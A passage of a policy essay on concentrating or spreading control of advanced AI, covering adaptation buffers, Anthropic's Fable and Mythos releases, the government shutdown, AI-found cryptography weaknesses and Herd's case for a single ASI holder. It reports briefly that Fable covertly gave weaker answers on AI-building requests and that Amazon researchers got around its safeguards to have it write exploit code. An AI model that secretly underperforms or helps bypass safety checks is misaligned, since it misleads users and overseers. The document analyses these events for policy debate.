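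| Sealed laboratory | Everyone, inside the seal | Users inside the seal, but nothing can leave | The leading force | The leading force, but only by withholding new laboratories |
| Hosted model with strong limits (Fable 5) | The public, on the company's terms | The company | The company, under government pressure | The company or the government, at any moment |
| Hosted model with fewer limits (Mythos 5) | Selected partners | The company | The company and the government | The company or the government, at any moment |
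| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | The same people | Each user, for their own copy | Nobody, short of seizing computers |

Owners of limited assemblers would be more independent than customers of a hosted model, because their machines would keep working even if the maker turned against them. But the maker could not repair or recall machines it had already handed out, whereas a company can fix a fault in a hosted model for all its users at once. If someone learned to unlock an assembler, they could use it to build replicators without limits.

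### Toner's adaptation buffers

Drexler treated restriction as a way to gain time. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why that time is limited and how people could use it.

Training the best AI model costs more every year, but matching any given level of ability soon becomes much cheaper. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a laptop with a good gaming chip within a couple of years. Governments can therefore track who is building the most advanced models, but they can't permanently stop people from getting a model good enough to help with a particular attack. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of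 land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argued that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that it hinders good uses as well as harmful ones.

Toner proposes instead to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when experts can clearly see a dangerous ability coming and when it becomes widely available. Suppose evaluators realise in January that models will be able to plan a certain attack by June, and freely available models can do it by June of the next year. Defenders then have 17 months to prepare, five of them before any model has the ability. Better forecasting would start the buffer earlier, and delaying the release of open models would make it last longer.

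She suggests helping power and water companies rework their security, and building new abilities into defensive software before attackers get them. Governments could defend against biological attacks by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as examples because she is not an expert in either field.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI, excluding AI systems that escape human control.

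A buffer also gives the original holder a head start, which Toner's essay does not address. While defenders prepare, the company that built the technology has the unrestricted version to itself. If machinery doubles yearly, a one-year buffer would leave the first owner with twice as much of it as an otherwise equal competitor who starts when the buffer ends. If machinery doubles monthly, the first owner would have about 4,000 times as much. A delay that protects people from criminals could therefore make the company or government that had the technology first impossible to challenge.

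### Staged release and the Fable shutdown

Anthropic tried a buffer in April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that the company gave large technology and security companies a preview of its Mythos model because it feared that such models would lead to more large-scale cyberattacks. The first partners in this scheme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to SecurityBrief, about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model to scan their systems, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

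The public got Fable on 9 June, nine weeks after that announcement. The buffer remained, because Fable's safeguards were supposed to block the most dangerous hacking abilities. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June had already let the government have up to 30 days with a powerful new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

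Fable had been on sale for three days when the US government restricted access to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, although the order did not require a complete shutdown.

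The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

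The government let a group of American organisations have Mythos back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

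Most of the public detail about this episode comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play down the danger. Its test results still matter because one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. An American order to Anthropic could not restrict that model. The order also showed how little control customers have over a hosted model, since they lost Fable overnight because of a dispute they had no part in.

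### The cryptography findings

A more serious test came at the end of the year. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

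The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

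The government's part is harder to establish. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American communications, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but could not say whether every company had agreed. The companies' statement doesn't mention a pause. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA was disputing the reports by 8 December.

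This was close to the buffer that Toner had in mind. The companies told defenders about the danger, kept the method to themselves and pressed everyone to upgrade. But the buffer may be short. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third could probably do the same. Rivals also learned from the announcement that there was something to find. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

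Secrecy also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently conflicting warnings that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrencies plunged. For months, a few companies and officials knew about weaknesses that might threaten everyone else's security. An agency that breaks codes could exploit such knowledge. The NSA's public call for faster upgrades, which close the holes, suggests that it put defence first in this case, but the public could not check that while the talks were secret.

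### Barak's argument against confining AI

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that safety should not become a reason to confine advanced AI to the government and a few laboratories. In *All Watched Over*, published on Windows on Theory, he recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s who hoped that small, cheap machines would free computing from large companies and the military. Personal computers partly fulfilled that hope, but AI is moving towards larger and more expensive data centres. Barak fears that concentrated power could be the "default path".

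He accepts that AI's risks are real and supports safeguards, but he objects to pursuing perfect safety, which he thinks would fail and take away people's liberty. He notes that there were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and that the NSA was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its mass surveillance, but he thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case. He concludes that no party, including a well-behaved AI, "should have a monopoly on intelligence". He also doubts that a small group could hold the technology for now and share it later, and compares this hope to violent revolutions that promised freedom and produced dictators.

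The historical comparison is useful but incomplete, because no spy or terrorist of those periods could have released a machine that copied itself around the world. Governments could make mistakes and still have the chance to learn from them. Barak wants people to judge both the risks and the safeguards by evidence. That works well for frequent, moderate harms such as ordinary cyberattacks, but less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

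His argument is stronger against what companies do in private. In an earlier essay, Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, he warned that a company might keep its best models to itself and use them to train their successors. A company with no close rival would be especially tempted to do this, while two companies of similar strength would each have a reason to release their models to win customers. Wide use therefore protects people only if the public can use models close to the best. If the public always gets a version several generations old, restricted making begins to look like control by a small group.

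### Whoever sets the limits

A provider can also use its limits to stop customers from becoming competitors. When Anthropic released Fable, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but kept them.

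This was nearly pure restricted making, since customers could use the model for almost anything except building a rival to it. Howard, who had warned in 2023 that insiders would gain this kind of advantage, objected that Anthropic still let itself use the model for such research. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said the policy strengthened the claim that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic said in its defence that the limits avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its rules. That may be true, but the policy also protected Anthropic's lead, and outsiders could not easily tell which purpose mattered more.

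Governments can hide limits too. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He found no clear reason for the secrecy. He describes the arrangement as something like "a secret regulatory regime", though he welcomes the cooperation behind it. By late 2026, the limits on the strongest American models came from company policy, private consultation and occasional government orders. Companies had also made voluntary promises, such as the safety commitments that six of them signed at the White House in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

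These limits bind only the companies that accept them or have to obey them. Once a rival can build an equally strong model, it can sell or give away an unrestricted version. The restrictions then burden honest users of the original model and do little to stop anyone else. The leading country could try to restrict every rival as well, but that would take far more extensive controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. AI's nearest equivalent is advanced chips, which are a bottleneck for building the strongest models but a much weaker one for running older models.

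Restricted making therefore looks most useful as a temporary measure. It needs a set period, a plan for what defenders will do in that time, and rules for the group allowed to make the technology as well as for the public.

### Choosing the limits democratically

The limits could be set through public review, as Drexler proposed, rather than by companies and security agencies alone. He left open who would conduct the review and how they would settle disagreements. Anthropic has called for a legal process that would let the government block unsafe releases. It wants the process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts, with the same rules for every leading developer.

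Such a process needs an agreed way to judge how serious a failure is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun to draft a scale for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. It would score each one on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
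- how easily others could find it.

On this scale the Amazon technique would probably have scored low, since weaker models found the same flaws. A published standard might have spared users the shutdown, or at least given the government a reason that others could examine. But the companies drafting it have a financial interest in low scores, so somebody independent should set the thresholds.

Ordinary people can help set the limits. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. Only about half of the public's rules overlapped with those Anthropic had written itself. The exercise showed that a public process can produce rules a developer can use, but Anthropic remained free to ignore them. A citizens' panel would have more power if a company needed its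 consent to add a limit, or if limits lapsed after a year unless the panel renewed them.

Barak has also proposed rules for the government's own AI. The AI would have to put the constitution and other laws ahead of its instructions, and the public could request records of its prompts and communications. These rules would make unlawful orders harder to carry out and easier to discover. They would do less about secret programmes, since governments can usually withhold classified records.

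Secrecy is the hardest problem for any democratic version. Nobody could hold a useful public vote on a weakness in encryption without alerting attackers to it. Voters could still decide in advance what kinds of discovery a company may keep secret, for how long, and who must be told. They could leave the details to a small elected committee with security clearance. The committee's inspectors would also need access to the models a company uses internally, because otherwise they would be regulating only the versions it sells.

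## The case for one holder or a small group, and what secure power does to people

Under restricted making, a few people have the complete technology and everyone else uses a limited version. Some writers would go further and let one person or a small group keep all of it, along with the means to stop anyone else from building it. Most of them dislike this answer but defend it because they expect a catastrophe if many people hold the technology, and because a ruler whom nobody could overthrow might behave better than past rulers.

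The fullest statement of the case is Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Herd, who compared personal AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, assumes that the AI is obedient, meaning that it reliably does whatever its holder wants. He developed the argument while debating cousin_it, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. They exchanged about ten rounds of private drafts over a month, each revising his statement in response to the other's, and published while they still disagreed.

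### Herd's four premises

1. When many people hold AI that can build better AI and new weapons, no balance among them lasts.
2. Most people wish others more good than ill.
3. Past rulers did most of their harm out of rivalry, fear, greed and ignorance.
4. Secure power over a superintelligence removes these causes.

Herd concludes that a single secure holder would probably treat people well, and would be less dangerous than a crowd of rivals.

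He thinks earlier balances of power held partly because rulers needed their subjects, and partly because nobody could quickly invent new forms of power. With AI that improves itself, any holder might suddenly pull ahead, so holders may gain by striking first, and the most vicious one may win. Close surveillance of every computer and workshop could prevent this, but whoever ran it would have the supreme power that spreading the technology was supposed to avoid. All this assumes that attack beats defence in at least one important field.

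The second premise requires only a little goodwill. Most people give little to strangers, but few give nothing. Generosity normally requires some sacrifice, but the owner of a superintelligence and of factories that build factories could make everyone rich by giving an order, and would hardly notice the expense.

Herd supports the third premise with examples from history. Russian nobles could not free their serfs without impoverishing themselves, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. Herd says he learned about this period entirely by asking AI models. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Ignorance also did enormous damage. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in the following years. Herd thinks famines caused by this sort of mismanagement killed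 far more people than malice did.

The imagined ruler would have none of these problems. He would not need anyone's labour or fear a revolt, and he might not grow old. He could ask an honest and extremely capable AI for advice about anything. Over decades or centuries he would hear his critics, ask the AI whether they had a point, and gradually improve. This is what Herd means by saying that secure power "purifies".

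Herd puts the chance of a good to very good outcome under one such ruler at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%. He expects the bad outcomes to come mostly from a ruler who is sadistic or has no empathy. Herd would prefer a small cooperative group, because averaging its members' wishes would dilute the influence of a member like that. He would prefer even more that the group take direction from a democratic process.

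Herd does not want anyone to build superintelligence yet. He would prefer a slowdown or a pause, and calls concentration a compromise with what seems practical. He says he would be undecided between concentration and proliferation if not for the danger of an AI that nobody controls, which grows with each extra developer. A good part of his case is therefore about accidents, and would stand even if he were wrong about rulers.

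Herd's estimates also depend on his definition of a good future, which is one that both the people living in it and most thoughtful people today would approve of. A ruler with a superintelligence could manufacture the approval of the people living in it. When a reader suggested that a ruler might want to control what people thought of him, Herd answered that engineering everyone's admiration need not be very harmful in itself, but many people would consider that future bad.

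### A monopoly shared by two governments

In a 2025 LessWrong post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a writer named Felix supports concentration on different grounds. He expects AI to make some cheap and hugely destructive weapons possible, and the cost of training such an AI to keep falling. Controls that start late would therefore have to be far more invasive, and might still fail.

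He thinks the United States and China will probably nationalise the first laboratories to reach superintelligence. The two governments could then use their lead to keep everyone else out, perhaps by taking over the whole supply chain for AI, much as the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The public would still use AI once the governments had removed its dangerous abilities. A superhuman AI medical researcher could design new drugs for anyone but would refuse to design a pathogen.

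Felix argues that the outcome might be tolerable even if a handful of officials ended up controlling nearly all labour. Only a few of them would need to care slightly about everyone else, because a comfortable life for billions would cost a tiny fraction of what they owned. The generous few could stop their less generous colleagues from pushing them aside by threatening to retaliate with devastating weapons, as North Korea does to hold off the much stronger United States.

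The retaliation argument conflicts with the rest of the case. A monopoly is supposed to keep such weapons out of many hands, but several people inside this one would need to have them and be ready to use them. Two rival governments would also lack the security that Herd's psychological argument requires, since he wants a holder with no rivals. Felix relies on rivals to protect the public, so each argument undermines the arrangement that the other recommends.

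One reader replied to Felix's essay that people have an urge to dominate others as well as to help them, and that in many people the urge to dominate is much stronger. The reader gave the example of North Korea, whose weapons protect its rulers from foreigners and do nothing for its citizens. Felix agreed that he had given too little weight to powerful people who want bad outcomes, though he thought North Korea was also a good argument for stricter limits on who gets such weapons. He had written the essay in two hours to test the idea. He would prefer to build everyone's welfare and political rights into the technology from the start.

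### Cousin_it's statement

Cousin_it argues that how a ruler treats people depends mostly on how much weaker they are than the ruler. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character cannot explain the difference.

Herd would say that rubber explains it, and that an AI ruler would have no use for forced labour. Cousin_it answers that the early United States did not need Native Americans either, and they fared terribly. Herd blames greed for land. He has a point, but a holder of self-reproducing factories might still want land, at least until the factories spread beyond the Earth.

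A ruler might be so rich that he could easily spare some territory for his favourite creatures. Cousin_it asks why those creatures would be us. The ruler could design new ones, or keep the people he liked and discard the others. He could do this without being cruel, simply because he preferred something else.

A well-meaning ruler could do harm too. Cousin_it imagines one who forces conversion therapy on gay people, or who tries to create a "New Soviet Man". His AI might not restrain him, because rulers like advisers who agree with them. Cousin_it cites the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions on Claude as a sign that governments already want AI that doesn't second-guess them.

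Herd replies that a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if asked, and that the owner would remember asking. But he concedes that people distance themselves from anyone who raises painful questions, and that this will lead rulers to tell their AI to flatter them. This concession weakens his claim that secure power removes ignorance.

cousin_it expects that competition among several overlords would favour those who spent least on ordinary people. He would rather spread AI widely, and he trusts other people's AI to stop most attacks. His example is India, which had repeated famines under British rule and none on that scale after independence. But independence gave Indians votes rather than weapons of mass destruction, so the example supports making rulers answer to the people they govern. A public authority might achieve that just as well as personal AI.

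### Comfort, reflection and the ruler's adviser

Other LessWrong readers disputed that a secure ruler would keep improving. One argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often grow morally because something has gone wrong in their lives, and they tend to try entertainment before self-improvement. A ruler with a superintelligence would never run out of entertainment. The same reader imagined giving the power to a three-year-old who gets every wish and faces no difficulty unless he asks for it, and few people would expect that child to become the best version of himself.

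Reflection also might not make people kinder. Herd expects most people who reflect long enough to arrive at something like libertarian utilitarianism, keeping plenty for themselves while wanting others to be free and happy. His critic thought this was the sort of conclusion Herd's own circle finds natural. Many people care less about consistency than about faith, loyalty or tradition, and thinking for a century could make them more devoted to those.

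An AI adviser would also influence the result. It could truthfully tell the ruler that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism, Christianity, Scientology or an ideology it had invented for him. Whoever trained the AI would then have helped choose the ruler's values, perhaps without meaning to.

Herd answered that his argument doesn't need rulers to change. If most people already wish others more good than ill, then as rulers they would only have to tell the AI to make life better for everyone. This is a more modest claim than saying that power makes people better, and it is easier to believe. But if power doesn't improve rulers, the outcome depends on what the ruler is like on the first day, and therefore on who gets the job.

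### Two compatible warnings

As they exchanged drafts, Herd realised that he and cousin_it were mostly making separate points. Cousin_it warned against putting an elite in charge of everyone else, while Herd warned against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world. The two men largely accept each other's warnings. Both would prefer that nobody build such an AI, or that its builders make it follow human morality rather than one person's orders.

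They are also closer on present policy than their titles suggest. Herd thinks that open-weight models probably make the world safer for now, and possibly for another generation. He wants restrictions only as AI approaches the point where it could improve itself unaided or seize control. He expects that whoever is leading the race, probably the US president of the day, will decide when that point has come, so the person who benefits most from a monopoly would also decide when it was necessary.

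The remaining dispute is about which danger to accept if people insist on building obedient superintelligence. The answer depends partly on whether secure power makes people better, worse or neither, and psychologists have at least studied milder forms of power.

### Experiments on power

Many experiments create a feeling of power by asking people to remember a time when they controlled someone else. This method, called power priming, has proved unreliable. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, priming did not make people feel significantly more powerful. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, an experiment with 1,632 people, found that participants were more likely to guess the hypothesis after priming than after being given control over resources. Power still appeared to increase risk-taking, but the effect was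 small.

The psychologist Adam Galinsky and his co-authors suggest that the replications may have failed because participants struggled to remember a time when they had power. In four experiments, recalling such a time had weaker or even opposite effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour when people found the memory hard to retrieve.

Research on social class has similar problems. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* criticises a set of influential studies whose median sample was only 115 people. One paper reported seven experiments in which higher-class people behaved less ethically, and a critic argued that such consistent results were unlikely without publication bias. Even if the findings hold, wealth is not the same as power over others.

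*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) used a better method, because it gave people control over real money. The first experiment had 478 participants from a Swiss business school, of whom 162 became leaders by chance. Each leader chose how to divide money with one or three followers, who were in the same room and had no say. The table shows the choices at the two extremes.

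| Leader's choice | Low power: one follower, three options | High power: three followers, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Leader 10, follower 7 | Leader 10, each follower 7 |
| Equal | Leader 9, follower 9 | Leader 9, each follower 9 |
| Selfish | Leader 15, follower 1 | Leader 15, each follower 5 |
| Most selfish | Not available | Leader 25, each follower 1 |

Having more followers and having more options each made leaders more corrupt, but the design leaves some doubt about why. The selfish choice cost a lone follower 6 but each of three followers only 2, so it may have felt milder with three followers. The fourth option also offered much more money, so it increased temptation as well as power.

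The second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Participants first helped set a standard for how a leader should behave. Honest people made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) suggested that a growing sense of entitlement might be the link, but noted that not everyone misuses power.

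These leaders were secure because their followers could not remove them, punish them or refuse the deal, yet many leaders still took more than their share. Security alone evidently doesn't make people generous. Herd could fairly answer that the students still wanted the money, whereas the owner of a superintelligence would already have everything money can buy. No experiment has tested security and unlimited wealth together.

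Other results fit Herd's view better. *When those who know do share* reports five experiments, with 1,305 people in all, which found that power did not make people keep useful information from their group. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) also reports five experiments, in which most leaders served the group's goals. The exceptions were leaders who had a strong desire to dominate and whose position was unstable. They would, for example, exclude a highly skilled member or stop a capable one from influencing the task. This is close to what Herd predicts, since the threat of losing power brought out their selfishness.

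But Maner and Mead also found that the selfish behaviour disappeared when the group was competing with a rival group, which gave the leader a reason to want capable followers. Herd's ruler would be more secure without an outside rival, but he would also lack one of the things that stopped insecure leaders from acting selfishly.

Power over other people differs from freedom from their influence, and Herd's ruler would have both. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated an experiment on this difference with 295 people instead of the original 113. It confirmed only some of the earlier results, but people with power over others stereotyped less than people who were only free from others' influence. If that finding holds up, that freedom may be more harmful than power over others.

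### Who reaches the top

Even if power changed nobody, the people who seek it might be unusual. Maner and Case distinguish gaining rank through dominance, which relies on force and intimidation, from gaining it through prestige, which relies on skills that others respect. A contest to control the world's most powerful technology could reward either. A founder needs the trust of investors and staff, but the last stage of the contest might favour whoever was most willing to crush competitors.

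Even a small selection bias in favour of cruel people would matter, because only one person would rule. Herd guesses that less than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but accepts that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. If 1% of people would make cruel rulers, and they are three times as likely as anyone else to win supreme power, the chance of getting a cruel ruler is about 3%, rising to about 9% if they are ten times as likely. Herd's range of 1–10% therefore allows for quite strong selection, but only if his starting figure is right and power doesn't make people worse.

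A group offers some protection because, as with three independent bodies, the other members can outvote a single dangerous one. But people who seize power together usually choose one another, and a ruthless founder may choose ruthless partners.

### Rule by one and rule by several

Dictatorships provide a rougher test on a much larger scale. The economist Bryan Caplan studied the most extreme ones in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that only a small fraction of their brutality was needed to keep power, and that most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the regime. Herd's list of causes leaves out the conviction that people should be remade. A ruler who wants to remake humanity would not stop because he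 felt safe, and he would have better tools for doing it.

Caplan also notes that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. It softened under their successors. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

Herd could answer that Stalin and Mao may have been safer than they felt. Stalin kept purging his colleagues, and Mao began the Cultural Revolution partly to regain authority he had lost after the Great Leap Forward. Herd could also answer that much of the killing came from ignorance. Of the 65 million deaths that Caplan attributes to Maoist China, 30 million came from the famine that the Great Leap Forward caused, when officials were afraid to report bad news.

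Both answers have limits. If men with that much power still felt threatened, a future ruler might too, whatever his AI told him. Good information also doesn't help a ruler who won't believe it. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan partly blames the concentration of power for such misjudgements, because it made the fate of millions depend on one leader's quirks.

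Colleagues who can replace a ruler may restrain him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, whereas other leading Communists removed Khrushchev peacefully and did not bring back mass murder. But two countries are too few to show that sharing power made the later governments milder. Caplan's own explanation is that the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

### Evidence about a ruler who has never existed

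All this evidence is indirect, because no one has ever held power that was absolute, permanent and free of material need. But it can still rule out simple theories. Most of Maner and Mead's leaders served their groups, so power does not corrupt everyone. Security does not reliably make people generous either, since the Swiss leaders were secure and still took the money.

Experiments can't show how often a secure ruler would turn out badly. Their participants held power for a short time, over small sums, and knew that researchers were in charge. Over a century, an effect too small to notice in an hour might fade, or it might accumulate until the ruler was unrecognisable.

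There have been no such rulers, so Herd's figures express a judgement about human nature, and he says his guesses are unreliable. Even a historical record would settle little unless it was long. If one of thirty such rulers had been monstrous, that would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 1% or 10%. With no record at all, the evidence cannot refute a reader who thinks the chance of a terrible outcome is 30%, and at that level the case for one holder looks much worse.

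### How long a bad ruler could last

People could learn from past tyrannies because those tyrannies ended. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual reasons they ended. Caplan thinks succession mattered most. In his account, totalitarian states had to let their elites see the outside world or fall behind it, and elites who saw how much better other people lived lost faith in the system. Eventually one of these disillusioned elites took power and relaxed the system.

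A single holder of self-reproducing technology could close off these ways out. If it ruled the whole world, people would have no other society to compare the regime with, and no foreign army could defeat it. Caplan adds that brain scans might expose hidden sceptics, genetic screening might produce more obedient citizens, and life extension could remove the problem of succession. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in peak condition.

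He gave rough estimates of the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Everything he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
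| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last figure is 250 times the one above it, and it assumes a world government that begins democratically and later decays. A world that began under one unelected person would start much closer to totalitarianism. But Caplan doubted that whoever made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could keep it to themselves long enough to conquer everyone else. 80,000 Hours puts the overall risk of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither estimate is much more than an informed guess.

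Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he worries that people have often exaggerated the doom. He argues that those who call for unity against a threat to humanity should consider that unity may be more dangerous than the threat.

Under a temporary monopoly, one holder would keep the technology until defences were ready and then share it, but nobody could make a holder with secure power keep that promise. Herd thinks such a person is unlikely to bind himself to any future course, because that would mean giving up freedom. Herd finds this reassuring, since a ruler could still change his mind for the better, but the ruler could also decide not to step down. Any limits on him would have to be in place before he took control, for example in an AI that obeyed only several people acting together and stopped obeying them after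 a fixed date.

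## How many holders would turn the technology on others

Herd prefers one secure ruler to many holders because he expects at least one of them to attack the others. The chance of a successful attack depends on how many people hold the technology, how often a holder attacks, and how often defence stops the attack.

### The many-holders formula

Suppose each of *N* holders has a chance *p* of launching a catastrophic attack in a given year, and defence stops an attack with probability *d*.

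1. One holder succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and so causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *d*).
2. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*N*.
3. The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*N*.

If *p*, the chance that a holder turns the technology on others in a given year, is one in a million, a million holders would make an average of one attempt a year. Some years would have none, so with no defence the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 63%. A billion holders would make about 1,000 attempts a year, and defence would have to stop 99.999% of them to keep the yearly risk to 1%.

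*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) used nearly the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people can end it. Sotos counted only people who could both make and deliver a weapon. He counted about two for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For engineered organisms, he searched the medical literature and found almost 180,000 people who had written at least five papers involving genetic techniques in eight years. He acknowledged that far fewer were engineering organisms, but the figure suggests how many people might quickly learn to.

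*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) supposes that each of these 180,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. Civilisation would then have an even chance of ending within 3.8 years. If an attack were so expensive that only 2,755 people or organisations could mount one, that period would be 251 years.

| Holders | Yearly risk without defence, if *p* is one in a million | Yearly risk without defence, if *p* is one in 100 million | Defence needed to cut the first risk to 1% |
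|---|---|---|---|
| 2,755 | 0.3% | 0.003% | None |
| 180,000 | 16% | 0.2% | 94.4% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | 99% |
| 1 billion | Almost certain | Almost certain | 99.999% |

### Where the formula is too simple

The formula gives every holder the same chance of attacking. If 999,999 out of a million holders would never attack and the last one certainly would, the average chance per holder is still one in a million, but the yearly risk of an attack is 100% instead of 63%.

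Uncertainty about people in general has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that *p* is one in 100,000 for everybody and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is again one in a million, but the risk in the first year is only about 10%. Sotos's claim that any spread in *p* makes survival less likely is true of differences between holders but not of this shared uncertainty. A single quiet year with a million holders would be strong evidence that *p* was zero, but people would get that evidence only after taking the risk.

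Holders may not act independently, since a war or a new ideology could move many of them to attack at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same AI models. For the same average number of attacks, clustering leaves more years without attacks, but a defence that can handle one attack at a time may not survive fifty in a week. Defence failures can cluster too. If defence collapses completely one year in a hundred, a billion holders face a yearly risk of about 1% even if it is perfect the rest of the time.

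Finally, *p* can change as the technology spreads. The first holders may be screened professionals, while some later ones will get the technology to attack others. Each attacker may also try more often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore estimates the number of criminals separately from the number of attacks each one attempts. Experts at its workshop on ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, thought AI could greatly reduce the time an attack takes. But some doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often, because more attacks might attract attention. They also thought the hardest part of joining a gang was being accepted. One gang, LockBit, asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit.

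### Wish, ability and persistence

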